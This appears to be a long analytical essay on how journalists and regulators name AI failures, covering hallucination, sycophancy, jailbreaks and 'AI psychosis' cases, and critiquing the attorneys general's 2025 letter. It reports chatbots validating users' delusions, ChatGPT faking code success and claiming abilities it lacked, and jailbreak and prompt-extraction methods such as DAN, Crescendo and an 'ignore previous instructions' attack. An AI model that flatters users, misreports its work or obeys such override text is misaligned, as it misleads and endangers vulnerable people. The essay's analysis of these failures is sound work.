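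News coverage soon mixed the two senses. In November 2023 Cade Metz reported on tests by the start-up Vectara, which had asked chatbots to summarise documents and found that they invented details between 3% and 27% of the time. This was hallucination in the narrow sense. But an Australian site reprinted the story as *Chatbots may 'hallucinate' more often than many realise*, with an introduction that used the word to mean chatbots "veering from the truth". Someone who read only the headline and introduction could easily have concluded that up to 27% of all chatbot answers were false.

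Dictionaries adopted the broad sense that same autumn, when Cambridge Dictionary and Dictionary.com both chose "hallucinate" as their word of the year for 2023. Under Cambridge's new definition, an AI hallucinates when it produces false information. Dictionary.com's definition also requires that the false information be contrary to the user's intent and presented as fact, which excludes a short story the user requested.

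Researchers used "hallucination" no more consistently than journalists did, so the press had no settled technical meaning to distort. *AI Hallucinations* (2024), a review of definitions in the research literature, lists one from 2023 that includes logical fallacies, bias and plagiarism. Another covers any response unfaithful to the training data, so a model that correctly contradicted a myth in its training data might count as hallucinating.

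### Sycophancy

Researchers gave "sycophancy" a more precise meaning. In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra used "sycophant" for a hypothetical model that pursues human approval above all else. In December 2022 Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic developed a way to measure sycophancy. They began each prompt with a short biography of a user who held certain views, then asked a question related to those views. On questions about philosophy and AI research, the largest models gave answers matching the user's view more than 90% of the time. In 2023 Jerry Wei and colleagues at Google found that models would even endorse incorrect sums they otherwise rejected if the user endorsed them first.

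Tests for sycophancy keep the question the same and change only what the user believes. If the answer changes, the model is sycophantic. Its tone doesn't matter, so a curt "Yes, that's correct" is sycophantic if the model would have told a user with a different belief the opposite.

Tone became central to the meaning of "sycophancy" in the news in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and described the update's behaviour as "overly flattering or agreeable". Users had posted examples of extravagant praise, which were funny and easy to quote. In this sense, a gushing reply is sycophantic even if it is accurate, and people may not notice when a model politely drops a correct answer under pressure.

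The word "sycophancy" then began to appear in stories about deaths. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg, who had confided paranoid beliefs to ChatGPT for months, killed his mother and himself. A news report in the AI Incident Database defined sycophancy as a bot being "overly flattering and agreeable to users". This was still OpenAI's definition from the spring, but in a story about a murder it seemed to explain how a chatbot could feed a delusion. The report also gave ChatGPT's memory feature, which carried the same delusional story from one conversation to the next, as another possible cause.

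Reporters had described similar cases before they had "sycophancy" as an explanation. In 2023 a Belgian man died by suicide after talking to a chatbot on an app called Chai, and the Columbia Journalism Review wrote that the software appeared to have encouraged him. That wording describes what the program produced, while calling it "sycophancy" also attributes it to a general tendency, which makes separate deaths look like cases of one defect. They may be, but a reporter who uses the word needs evidence that the chatbot was agreeing with something the user had already expressed, because a chatbot that brings up suicide unprompted has failed in a different way.

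Some commentators treated sycophancy as a rule that companies had written into their chatbots. Psychiatric Times (2025) blamed "programing that forces compulsive validation". No company is known to have programmed such a rule, and research on human-feedback training describes a tendency among raters to favor agreement, which training can amplify. By then, researchers were also extending the word "sycophancy" to social harm. The title of an October 2025 paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, refers to effects on users rather than wrong answers.

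### Jailbreak

The word "jailbreak" came from phone owners, not researchers. From 2007, they used it for removing Apple's restrictions on the iPhone so that they could install software Apple had not approved. The word sounded rebellious but fairly harmless. In 2010, the US Librarian of Congress exempted the practice from a federal ban on breaking digital locks.

ChatGPT users borrowed the word "jailbreak" within weeks of the chatbot's release in November 2022. In their best-known jailbreak, "DAN", short for "Do Anything Now", they told the model to play a character with no rules. CNBC reported in February 2023 on a version that threatened the character with death if it refused. Academic papers followed, including *Jailbroken*, by Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt, in July 2023.

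Unlike a phone jailbreak, which alters the phone's software, a chatbot jailbreak leaves the model unchanged. It works because the model's training to refuse did not cover that kind of request. The word "jailbreak" misleadingly suggests that someone broke through a sound safeguard, when the safeguard may have had a gap from the start.

News stories soon confused jailbreaks with prompt injection, in which a third party plants the instruction. In February 2023 a Stanford student, Kevin Liu, got Bing's new chatbot to reveal its hidden instructions by telling it to ignore what it had been told before. Ars Technica called this a prompt injection attack, although Liu was the user. The label was understandable, because early examples of prompt injection included users who attacked an app through its own text box. Simon Willison, the programmer who coined "prompt injection" in 2022, was still explaining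 the difference in March 2024. The confusion matters most when reporters call a prompt injection a jailbreak. If a planted web page makes an assistant leak someone's email and the headline describes the assistant as "jailbroken", readers may blame the victim.

When a program's safeguards are weak or absent, calling its harmful output a jailbreak wrongly implies that the user had to get around effective ones. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, a reporter who tried the Chai app received "different methods of suicide with very little prompting", and the creator of another program, FreedomGPT, said it had no guardrails around sensitive topics.

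The word "jailbreak" is hardest to apply when users just kept asking. In a jailbreak called Crescendo, which Microsoft researchers described in 2024, an attacker starts with harmless questions and builds on each answer until the model produces something it would have refused at the outset. A distressed person can have much the same conversation over several weeks without trying to defeat anything. *The Dangerous Consequences of Chatbot Delusions*, the Wall Street Journal's account of its reporting for the Online Journalism Awards, describes such conversations and says that in many cases the AI ignored its guardrails "after prolonged use". OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The logs of an attack and of a distressed person's conversation may look the same, so whether to call one a jailbreak depends on what the user intended.

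Companies have an interest in how people answer that question. In February 2023, the Times columnist Kevin Roose asked Microsoft about a disturbing conversation he had had with Bing's chatbot. The company told him he had used it for too long, according to Fortune (2023). Microsoft did not call this a jailbreak, but it likewise attributed the problem to the user's behaviour.

### Where each word puts the blame

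The table uses Entman's four functions of a frame to compare what each word usually implies in a headline. "Sycophancy" has two rows because news stories use it in two senses.

| Word | Problem | Cause | Moral judgement | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | A false answer | A lapse inside the program | Nobody meant any harm | Check the answer, or wait for a better model |
| Sycophancy as flattery | An irritating, untrustworthy product | The company's training choices | The company courted its users | Withdraw or retrain the model |
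| Sycophancy as encouragement of harm | A user who loses touch with reality or comes to harm | A product that goes along with anything | The company put popularity before safety | Safety tests, warnings, legal liability |
| Jailbreak | Forbidden output | A user who got round the safeguards | The user is at fault | Stronger filters, bans on offenders |

Unlike the other two terms, "sycophancy" tends to lead people to blame the company, even though it describes a human trait just as "hallucination" describes a human experience. This is probably because OpenAI, in April 2025, attributed ChatGPT's flattery to an update it had made and could reverse. The public learned of "hallucination" without any such event, as a permanent feature of the technology.

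The rest of an article can override these implications. A story about a lawyer who files invented cases uses "hallucination" but blames the lawyer, and a story about how easily a ten-year-old jailbroke a chatbot makes its developer look careless. The New York Times' *A.I. Is Getting More Powerful, but Its Hallucinations Are Getting Worse* (2025) opens with a support bot for Cursor, a programming tool, that told customers about a policy that didn't exist, leading some to cancel their accounts. They had reason to complain that the company had let unchecked software speak for it, whatever had gone wrong inside the model. The word "hallucination" also doesn't indicate how strong an article's evidence is.

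Critics of the word "hallucination" object mainly that it obscures the company's responsibility. The United Nations University's *Concern Around Saying AI Hallucinates* argues that the word makes a fabrication seem like an almost charming human quirk and so "lets developers and companies off the hook". Voitl and Roth (2026), in *Frame-Checking Generative AI's Role in Transmitting News*, object that "hallucination" and "glitch" make errors look like passing bugs, when current ways of building and testing models encourage such errors.

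### Confabulation, bullshit and plain English

The most successful rival to "hallucination" is "confabulation", the clinical term for filling a gap in memory with a false story without meaning to deceive. The journalist Benj Edwards proposed it for chatbots in spring 2023. It is more accurate in one respect, because a chatbot that invents a birthday isn't perceiving anything. The US standards agency NIST adopted the term in its 2024 guidance on the risks of generative AI, and noted that "hallucination" and "fabrication" could lead people to attribute human characteristics to the systems. But "confabulation" is also a medical metaphor, since it describes something that happens to people, usually after brain damage.

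Researchers already use "confabulation" in conflicting ways. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) reserves the word for errors that a model repeats however a question is worded, and calls errors that depend on the wording "semantic illusions". That distinction is useful for choosing a remedy, but hardly anyone who learned "confabulation" from Edwards or NIST would guess it. The paper keeps "hallucination" as the general term, although it cites a survey in which about 40% of researchers preferred "fabrication".

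Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater proposed a more hostile replacement for "hallucination" in their 2024 paper *ChatGPT is bullshit*. They used the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of a bullshitter as someone who, unlike a liar, doesn't care whether a statement is true. They restated the case for general readers in Scientific American's *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*. When Macbeth sees a dagger that isn't there, his normally reliable eyesight has failed. They argue that a language model isn't designed to represent the world, so nothing has failed when it produces a falsehood. They also warn that "hallucination", a word from human psychology, encourages people to credit the program with agency, which shifts blame away from its programmers and users.

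The argument about Macbeth has weakened since. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced circuits in its Claude model that made it decline to answer by default and that switched off when it recognised a familiar name. In some hallucinations this mechanism malfunctioned, and a familiar name switched off the refusal even though the model lacked the facts to answer. "Bullshit" also has a drawback. Its proponents apply it to a chatbot's true statements too, so a company could halve its model's errors without reducing the amount of bullshit. The word also still likens the model to a person, and to one with a worse character than someone who hallucinates.

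The Scholarly Kitchen (2023), a blog about academic publishing, used several of these words in January 2023, after ChatGPT invented a study about tweets and citations. It compared ChatGPT to a phone's autocomplete and called everything the program writes bullshit. When ChatGPT "admitted" the fabrication, the blog said the bullshit had become a lie. The blog's own explanation of the technology gave no grounds for calling it a lie, which shows how hard it is to describe these programs without attributing human motives to them.

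Emily Bender, a linguist, and Nanna Inie, who studies how people use technology, want writers to stop looking for a better human metaphor. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, Bender and Inie (2026) argue that the media have let companies set the terms of the debate, and they recommend describing what people use a system to do. In examples that Glessmer (2026) collects from a longer paper Bender and Inie wrote with Peter Zukerman, "model mistakes" becomes "model errors", and "ChatGPT assisted students" becomes "the students used ChatGPT". The second change is a clear improvement because it makes the people who made the decision the subject of the sentence. Their later suggestion for hallucinations, "undesirable output", is less helpful because it would also cover insults, leaked passwords and bomb recipes, and so would group together more kinds of failure than "hallucination"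 does.

Their complaint is only partly right about the history. Companies did promote the term "hallucination", but academic researchers had already used it for decades. The Times attributed it to AI researchers in March 2023 and to the tech industry that May.

The best defence of "hallucination" is that people know the word. In an April 2023 Fox News poll cited by the Columbia Journalism Review, about half of voters were not very or not at all familiar with programs like ChatGPT. They could learn from a single memorable word that a fluent answer could be false, and use that word to search for the problem and complain about it. Bender and Inie themselves concede that technical descriptions mean little to the average user. There is also a case for a separate word for errors that nobody intended. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article in a journal on misinformation, argues that many existing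 remedies assume someone who means to communicate, so they don't suit errors that involve no belief or wish to persuade.

This defence supports having a common word more strongly than it supports using "hallucination". Inquirer Technology's *AI hallucination problem* (2023), an Associated Press story, lists "hallucination", "confabulation" and "just plain making things up" in one sentence, and the last needs no explanation. Like "hallucination", that phrase doesn't name the company, but a reporter can easily add the name.

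### "ChatGPT admitted"

The dispute is sharper when journalists report a chatbot's output as if it were testimony. In July 2025 the Wall Street Journal sent subscribers a notification that "ChatGPT admitted to fueling a man's delusions" in a moment of self-reflection. The man's mother had asked the chatbot to report what went wrong, and it produced text that read like a confession. The writer Parker Molloy argued in *Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings* that the chatbot had not reflected on anything, and that the wording presented a product as remorseful while drawing attention away from OpenAI. She made the same complaint about an NBC headline that month, "AI chatbot Grok issues apology for antisemitic posts", because xAI, the company that runs Grok, had written the apology.

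By Molloy's own account, the Journal's article did cover OpenAI's role. The reporter quoted Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI employee, who said that there had been evidence for years that sycophancy posed safety risks, but that OpenAI and other companies had not prioritized correcting it because they were trading that off "against shipping new models". The notification, which is all that many subscribers would have read, did not mention OpenAI.

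In January 2026 the same habit led to a factual error. Grok had generated sexualised images of young girls, and when Reuters asked xAI for comment, the company replied "legacy media lies". *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* (Ball, 2026) describes how a user asked Grok for a "heartfelt apology", and Grok's account posted one that expressed deep regret and promised that xAI was reviewing the matter. Reuters found the post and treated it as a statement. Newsweek reported that Grok had apologised, CNBC reported that it was fixing its safeguards, and a Guardian subheading read "xAI says it is working to improve systems". Reuters later amended its story. Ball adds that the outlet he was writing for had made the same mistake.

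Molloy's usual advice is to name the company instead of the chatbot. The Guardian named xAI and was still wrong, because xAI had said nothing. Checking who wrote the words would have prevented the error, whatever verb the headline used. The error also had a more definite effect than a misleading metaphor, because the Guardian reported that xAI had promised to act when it had not.

Such headlines may be less common than the critics imply. Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune of Iowa State University studied news writing from around the world and, according to News From The States, were surprised to find that it did not typically describe AI in human terms. Even a verb such as "learns" did not always, in context, treat the technology as a person. The critics and the researchers could both be right, because critics collect the worst headlines, which are often the most prominent. In 2023 Paris Martineau,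 a technology reporter, suggested to the Columbia Journalism Review that newsrooms use their style guides to ban anthropomorphizing chatbots. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology, told Ball that people normally use human metaphors for cars and ships, and need to suppress the habit only when the machine comes too close to seeming human.

### Does the wording change what readers think?

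Critics often assume that describing AI in human-like language changes how people think about it, and that the effect extends to policy. EPIC's *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, from an American privacy group, claims that such language lets large technology companies control the debate about regulation. Older experiments by Caitlin Fausey and Lera Boroditsky give some reason to expect an effect on blame. People who read that a Mrs Smith "toppled the candle" blamed her more, and thought she should pay more, than people who read that "the candle toppled". But experiments on AI have mostly found small effects or none.

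Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, asked 954 people to choose between pairs of fictional products, such as two health apps, and say which they would trust more. One product in each pair, chosen at random, had a human-like description. Overall, participants did not trust these products more than the others, though there were exceptions that depended on the kind of wording and the product. In the first of two rounds, when the descriptions portrayed the software as thinking or knowing, 54% to 64% of participants preferred the human-like version, depending on the product.

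In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of opinions with 815 American participants. Most read seven or eight pages of neutral explanatory articles about either language models or recommendation systems, either with human-like language or rewritten without it. For example, the human-like version said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Before and after reading, participants answered questions about AI's effect on society, the loss of human control and the value of safety testing. They also ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility for harms in short scenarios, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving the wrong opening hours.

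The researchers reported Bayes factors, which measure how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. With both technologies combined, 12 of the 13 outcomes favoured the hypothesis that the wording made no difference, and the last was inconclusive. A further group of 97 people read articles about catastrophic risks from AI and became more negative about AI's effect on society (a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and less confident in safety testing (a factor of 37). Even these articles did not change how much responsibility readers assigned to users or developers.

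This is good evidence that human-like wording in a single neutral article has little effect. It is weaker evidence about news of failures, because the participants read general explanations and everyone saw the harm scenarios in the same wording. For language models alone, the results on how responsible people held the user and the AI system were inconclusive.

*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) describes a smaller experiment that used a text closer to a news report. In it, 122 students at the University of South Carolina read about "Dr. A.I.", a language model whose dangerous health advice put many patients in hospital. One version made the AI the grammatical actor, and the other presented it as a tool. The students then rated responsibility from 1 to 100. Average ratings did not differ between the versions, but the ratings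 were bunched at several points on the scale. In a statistical model suited to such data, students held the company less responsible when the AI was the actor, and those with little experience of AI also held the AI more responsible.

That result supports the critics only weakly. It was barely statistically significant, the sample was small, and the effect on the company was stronger among students with more experience of AI, who ought to be harder to mislead. Across both versions, students gave the company an average of 70 points and the AI 49, so they still took the company into account.

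Other experiments on how AI is presented had mixed results. John Dorsch and Ophelia Deroy found, in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, that calling a car's AI "trustworthy" instead of "reliable" did not change how inclined people were to blame it. In a German experiment with 862 readers of a news-style article, machine-like wording increased trust in AI, the opposite of what critics of human-like wording would predict. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), people who watched a video that presented chatbots as companions credited them with more thought and emotion than people who saw other videos. Those critics would expect this result, but a video about companionship is a much larger change than one verb in a headline.

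None of these experiments compared "hallucinated" with "made up", or "jailbroke" with "kept asking", and none measured support for a particular law. They also tested brief exposure, whereas newspaper readers have seen these words for years. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that small effects could build up over time or matter across a large population. Researchers could easily run a more direct test by giving people the same story about a wrong drug dose, varying only whether the chatbot "hallucinated" it or the company's product "gave a false answer", and asking who should pay and whether the law should change.

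## How different failures were merged into "delusional" chatbots

In the summer of 2025, American newspapers described people who had come to believe extraordinary things during long conversations with chatbots. "Delusional" then referred to the users. By December, 42 attorneys general were applying the word to the chatbots' answers, and they defined it to include ordinary factual errors, misleading statements and human-like language.

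### The reports of summer 2025

The Star's *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025) is a reprint of Kashmir Hill's New York Times article of 13 June. Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan, had used ChatGPT for spreadsheets and legal advice before he asked it about the theory that reality is a computer simulation. ChatGPT soon applied the theory to him, writing that the world "was built to contain you" (quoted in Longreads, 2025). On its advice, Torres took more ketamine and cut ties with his family.

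On 20 July 2025, the Wall Street Journal published Julie Jargon's *He Had Dangerous Delusions. ChatGPT Admitted It Made Them Worse*, which profiled Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old IT worker on the autism spectrum. Irwin had asked ChatGPT to find flaws in his theory of faster-than-light travel, but it endorsed the theory instead. When he asked whether he was unwell, it replied, "Not by any clinical standard." Doctors diagnosed a severe manic episode with psychotic symptoms, and he later spent 17 days in hospital.

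In August the Times reported the case of Allan Brooks, a Canadian recruiter, and the Journal examined a large set of publicly available ChatGPT conversations. In its entry for the Online Journalism Awards, the Journal argues that similarities among these conversations show that the cases "aren't isolated incidents". The similarities show that the pattern recurs, but not how common it is.

Two names spread with the stories: "delusional spiral", which is close to the wording of the Times's August headline, and "AI psychosis", which became the usual label for the whole phenomenon. According to *Chatbot psychosis*, a Wikipedia article copied on Kris Yotam's wiki, "AI psychosis" is not a recognised diagnosis, and several psychiatrists object that the cases almost exclusively involve delusions, whereas psychosis can also include hallucinations and disordered thought. Moore, Anthis and colleagues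 (2026) prefer "AI delusions" in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, because it names a symptom rather than a diagnosis.

Hill's opening sentence blamed ChatGPT for distorting Torres's sense of reality. The technology blogger John Gruber (2025) objected the same day that she had presented a lot of evidence that ChatGPT fed Torres's delusions but none that it caused them. Longreads, which recommended the article, wrote that it showed how ChatGPT can "hallucinate", although much of what Hill described was encouragement.

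These cases also became known outside newspapers. In March 2025, before any of these articles, a woman complained to the US Federal Trade Commission that ChatGPT had told her son to stop taking his medication. *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* counts seven such complaints about delusions and paranoia. Brooks had described his experience on Reddit before the Times contacted him. But the coverage did reach people who write for policymakers. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), which summarizes sycophancy for policymakers and enforcers, states that Hill's article prompted it.

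### One conversation, four problems

Brooks's case is the easiest to analyze because he gave the Times his entire conversation history. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here's how it happens*, a reprint of the Times article, covers three weeks in May 2025 when Brooks, then 47, talked to ChatGPT for 300 hours. He wrote 90,000 words and received more than a million. The conversation began with a question about pi, and by the end Brooks believed he had found a formula that could take down the internet and power a levitation beam.

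Some of what ChatGPT wrote was false. It reported that its simulations had cracked the encryption that protects global payments, and that it could keep working while Brooks slept. It also called surveillance by a national security agency "probable". The mathematician Terence Tao, who reviewed the work for the Times, explained that a model asked for code to verify something will often "just cheat". ChatGPT wrote real programs at first, then faked success when they made little progress. This problem differs from guessing a birthday, and giving models credit for "I don't know" would not necessarily fix it. A separate program that ran the code and showed Brooks the result would have helped more.

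In other passages, ChatGPT validated Brooks's ideas, calling a vague one about time and numbers "revolutionary". Brooks, who had not finished high school, asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and ChatGPT reassured him each time. Once it listed people without formal degrees who had changed the world, including Leonardo da Vinci. The list was mostly accurate, but it was no evidence that Brooks's mathematics was sound. Both this conversation and Irwin's took place after OpenAI withdrew its overly flattering update to GPT-4o, so that update alone can't explain them.

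The conversation also weakened ChatGPT's safeguards. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, told the Times that chatbots are "improv machines" that build each reply on the story so far. Advice to get some sleep doesn't fit a story about a world-changing discovery. ChatGPT's memory feature, which OpenAI had extended that year, could carry such a story into a new chat.

The Times tested this by giving parts of the conversation to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Both encouraged Brooks much as ChatGPT had, no matter where in the conversation they started. But when Brooks described the discovery to Gemini in a new conversation, Gemini put the chance that it was real at close to 0%. The comparison is informal, since Brooks was already having doubts and worded his question differently. Still, the reporters supplied fewer than 20 messages each time, so a chatbot may not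 need weeks of conversation to go wrong if those messages already treat the discovery as real.

The last part is Brooks's own circumstances. He was skipping meals, sleeping little and using more cannabis than usual, and his best friend, who also believed in the discovery, encouraged him. Nina Vasan, a Stanford psychiatrist who read hundreds of pages of the chat, saw signs of a manic episode with psychotic features and thought his cannabis use was significant. Brooks disagreed that the cannabis mattered, and his therapist did not think he was psychotic or clinically delusional.

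| Part of the case | What happened | Remedy that fits |
|---|---|---|
| False statements | ChatGPT reported cracking encryption | Run the code independently; train the model to state what it cannot do |
| Validation | ChatGPT reassured Brooks more than 50 times | Reward correction in training; test whether answers change with the user's hopes |
| Weakening safeguards | Replies stayed within an established story | Test long conversations; have a model without the history assess the claim |
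| User's circumstances | Brooks lost sleep and used more cannabis | Prompt breaks; encourage contact with other people or a clinician |

An OpenAI support agent also saw more than one failure. After Brooks complained, the agent wrote that his experience "goes beyond typical hallucinations or errors" and that it revealed a critical failure in the company's safeguards.

### Do chatbots cause psychosis?

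The dispute over Brooks's diagnosis reflects a wider gap in the evidence. Psychiatrists have good reason to think chatbots can reinforce delusions, but have not shown that chatbots cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well.

Cause and effect are hard to separate because mania can make people sleep less, talk more and feel that they have made a great discovery. Someone in the early stages of a manic episode may therefore spend all night talking to a chatbot. The chatbot may then make the episode worse, and the chat log will look much the same as if the chatbot had started it.

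In the largest relevant study, researchers searched the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients. They found cases where chatbot use seemed to have done harm, mainly by worsening delusions, as NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns* (2026) reports. Moore and colleagues put the number at 38 patients, or about 7 in every 10,000. This rate is not a reliable estimate of the risk, because clinicians' notes mention chatbots only if the subject came up. The notes also can't show how these patients would have fared without chatbots.

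Before that study, according to PsyPost, most of the evidence came from media reports and online forums. The psychiatrist Hamilton Morrin still relied on media reports for a review in the *Lancet Psychiatry* in March 2026, analysing 20 of them. Campfyre's *First major study on 'AI psychosis' suggests chatbots can encourage delusions* is a copy of the Guardian's article about that review, so a newspaper was presenting research that drew on earlier news as a major study. In Statement's *Scientists warn chatbots may deepen psychosis* (2026), Morrin himself said it was unclear whether AI could trigger a new psychosis, but that it did make existing problems worse, most evidently in people with grandiose delusions.

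Individual cases support that distinction but don't settle it. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his 30s whose chatbot supported his delusions and contradicted medical advice. The title attributes the psychosis to a substance and gives the chatbot a secondary role. Clinicians could examine excerpts from the conversation, which are better evidence of reinforcement than a patient's recollection would be.

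Other psychiatrists use stronger language. Kumari and Otermans (2026) write in *Chatbot psychosis* that the phenomenon is "no longer just a hypothesis", but they also call for research into which factors cause it. The verb "linked" in Schechner and Jargon's (2025) headline, *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Say Doctors*, is compatible with either direction of causation. By August 2026 the research was still thin. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* covers seven articles on AI psychosis. Six were conceptual, and one tested chatbots on simulated users. To establish that chatbots cause new cases, researchers would need to follow similar people with different levels of chatbot use, starting before any symptoms appeared.

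### The attorneys general define two terms

On 9 December 2025, 42 attorneys general of US states and territories wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and the makers of several companion chatbots. They warned that "sycophantic and delusional outputs" might break state laws on consumer protection and defective products, and asked the companies to commit to 16 changes by 16 January 2026. The letter did not itself create any legal duties.

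The attorneys general's definition of sycophancy combines at least two sources. It begins with a model that "single-mindedly pursues human approval", which is close to how Ajeya Cotra used "sycophant" in 2021. It ends with a list that includes "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions, or reinforcing negative emotions". That wording comes from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), which used it to describe what the withdrawn GPT-4o update had done. The attorneys general don't credit OpenAI in the definition, but they cite its statement 39 footnotes later.

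The wording clearly comes from OpenAI, not a newspaper. OpenAI was describing one faulty product, and added that the effects had occurred "in ways that were not intended". The attorneys general copied that phrase into a general definition. There, it could exclude a companion app whose developer deliberately stirs up its users' emotions, which is probably the opposite of what they wanted. The list also extends sycophancy beyond agreement, since a chatbot can urge an impulsive action that the user had never considered.

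Their account of the cause also merges two kinds of feedback. They cite Sharma and colleagues for the claim that human-feedback training encourages models to match users' beliefs, then give thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as an example. Sharma and colleagues mainly studied people who compared pairs of answers, whereas the clicks come from ordinary ChatGPT users. The first of the 16 demands is mandatory training for everyone who provides such feedback. A company could train the raters it hires, but it could hardly train the hundreds of millions of people who can click a thumbs-up button.

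The second definition does more to merge different failures. It calls an output "delusional" if it is "either false or likely to mislead the user", and says the term "includes anthropomorphic outputs". In psychiatry, a delusion is a belief that a person keeps despite contrary evidence. The attorneys general instead apply the word to a chatbot's output, whether or not anyone believes it.

By this definition, a chatbot's statement is delusional if it gives the wrong birthday for someone. So is "I'm so happy you asked!" before a correct answer, because a program that writes about its happiness is presenting itself as human-like. A short story that a user requested might also count, since its contents are false. One advantage of the broad definition is that "likely to mislead" covers a chatbot that gives a user only the true facts that support a mistaken theory, which a definition limited to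 false statements would miss.

### Nine harms and their footnotes

The attorneys general list nine kinds of harm that "recent reports" linked to chatbots. For seven of them, the footnotes cite only press or magazine reports from Reuters, NPR, the TV stations WPTV and ABC7, the Times, the Journal and Psychology Today. A court order and a medical case report support the other two.

| Harm listed in the letter | Source in the footnote | Kind of source |
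|---|---|---|
| Death of a 76-year-old from New Jersey | Reuters, August 2025 | Press |
| Death of a 35-year-old from Florida | WPTV, June 2025 | Press |
| Murder-suicide of a 56-year-old and his mother, 83, in Connecticut | ABC7, September 2025 | Press |
| Suicide of a 14-year-old in Florida | Order in Garcia v. Character Technologies, May 2025 | Court |
| Suicide of a 16-year-old in California | NPR, September 2025 | Press |
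| Domestic violence | New York Times, June 2025 | Press |
| Poisoning | Case report on bromide poisoning, 2025 | Medical |
| Hospitalisation for psychosis | Wall Street Journal, July 2025 | Press |
| Other delusional spirals | New York Times, August 2025; Psychology Today, September 2025 | Press and magazine |

The attorneys general's letter cites all three of the summer's main articles and treats "delusional spirals" as a category of harm, with the August article as its source. These citations show that news coverage supplied much of the letter's evidence, but not that it prompted the letter, because the attorneys general also mention complaints to their own offices. The section on children relies more on an advocacy group than on the press. Eight of its ten examples cite a report by ParentsTogether Action on Character.AI accounts registered to children.

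Inside Investigator instead presented the letter as a response to President Trump's move against state AI laws. That move may have affected when the attorneys general sent the letter. But the drafters had begun collecting material about two months earlier, since some footnotes list web sources as last visited on 1 and 15 October.

The nine harms involve several kinds of failure. In the New Jersey case, a Meta chatbot insisted to a retired man that it was real and invited him to New York. In Irwin's case, ChatGPT endorsed a theory and told him he was well. The medical report describes a single patient with bromide poisoning, which the attorneys general described as "incidents of poisoning". The court order is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it came at an early stage, when judges assume a plaintiff's allegations are true.

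Some of the footnotes are careless. The footnote numbers for the chatbot quotations are two too low, so the one for "Crazy people don't ask 'Am I crazy'" leads to the Times article instead of the Journal's profile of Irwin, and those for three other quotations lead to the bromide report. The Journal's wording was also slightly different. One web link has a tag identifying ChatGPT as its source, which suggests that a drafter found the page through one of the products in question.

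Reporters then merged the cases further. PYMNTS's *Dozens of State AGs Demand AI Companies Fix 'Delusion' Outputs by Chatbots* (2025) lists a murder-suicide in Florida involving a 35-year-old man and his 83-year-old mother. The letter describes no such case. The reporter had combined the Florida man, who died in an encounter with police, with the mother and son in Connecticut. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *AG Sunday Leads Coalition of 42 Attorneys General in Letter* (2025), a press release from one of the lead offices, had listed the two cases separately.

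### Sixteen demands

The demands range from showing a line of text on the screen to reorganising the company. They also differ in how easily outsiders could check them. The table groups all 16 by what an outsider would have to examine and gives each demand's number in the letter.

| What to examine | Demands | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The screen | Permanent warning about harmful outputs (4) | Almost none |
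| Published documents | Incident logs and response times (9); data sources and known weak areas (11); test results before launch (12); rules for alerting police, parents or clinicians (15) | Confirming that they are complete |
| The model's behaviour | Safety tests before release (2); no encouragement of grooming, drug use, violence, self-harm or secrecy for children (14); conversations suited to the user's age (16) | Agreeing on a test and a pass mark |
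| The company's internal conduct | Policies and rater training (1); policies against manipulative design (5); safety decisions separate from revenue (6); named executives responsible (7); outside audits (8); protection for staff who raise concerns (13) | Getting access to the company |
| The response to a failure | Recall of dangerous products (3); notice to exposed users (10) | Deciding which outputs are serious enough |

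The eighth demand would help with several others, because auditors could inspect internal records and independent researchers could test models before release. Without such access, a regulator could confirm that a company had named a responsible executive, but not that the executive had the power to delay a launch.

Tests of chatbot behaviour are feasible if they target something specific. In a study that 404 Media covered, Grok and Gemini performed worst in conversations with delusional users, while the newest GPT model and Claude performed best. Differences of that size mean that developers can improve their chatbots' behaviour. The scoping review of mental health harms describes another test, in which chatbots were especially likely to reinforce delusions that simulated users expressed indirectly. A company that tested only openly delusional statements could therefore get a misleadingly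 good result.

No equivalent test exists for "delusional outputs" as the attorneys general define them. A factual quiz, a search for misleading omissions and a count of human-like phrases would give three different scores, and the letter has no rule for combining them. The duty to notify users applies to "potentially harmful" outputs, but a company would have to decide for itself which false answers, from a wrong dose to a wrong opening time, deserve a notice.

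### What "49% more" measures

Sycophancy is easier to measure, but the best-known figure is easy to misread. In March 2026, Myra Cheng and colleagues at Stanford published the final version of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* in *Science*. They reported that 11 models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". Headlines repeated the number, including *Sycophantic AI tells users they're right 49% more than humans do* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

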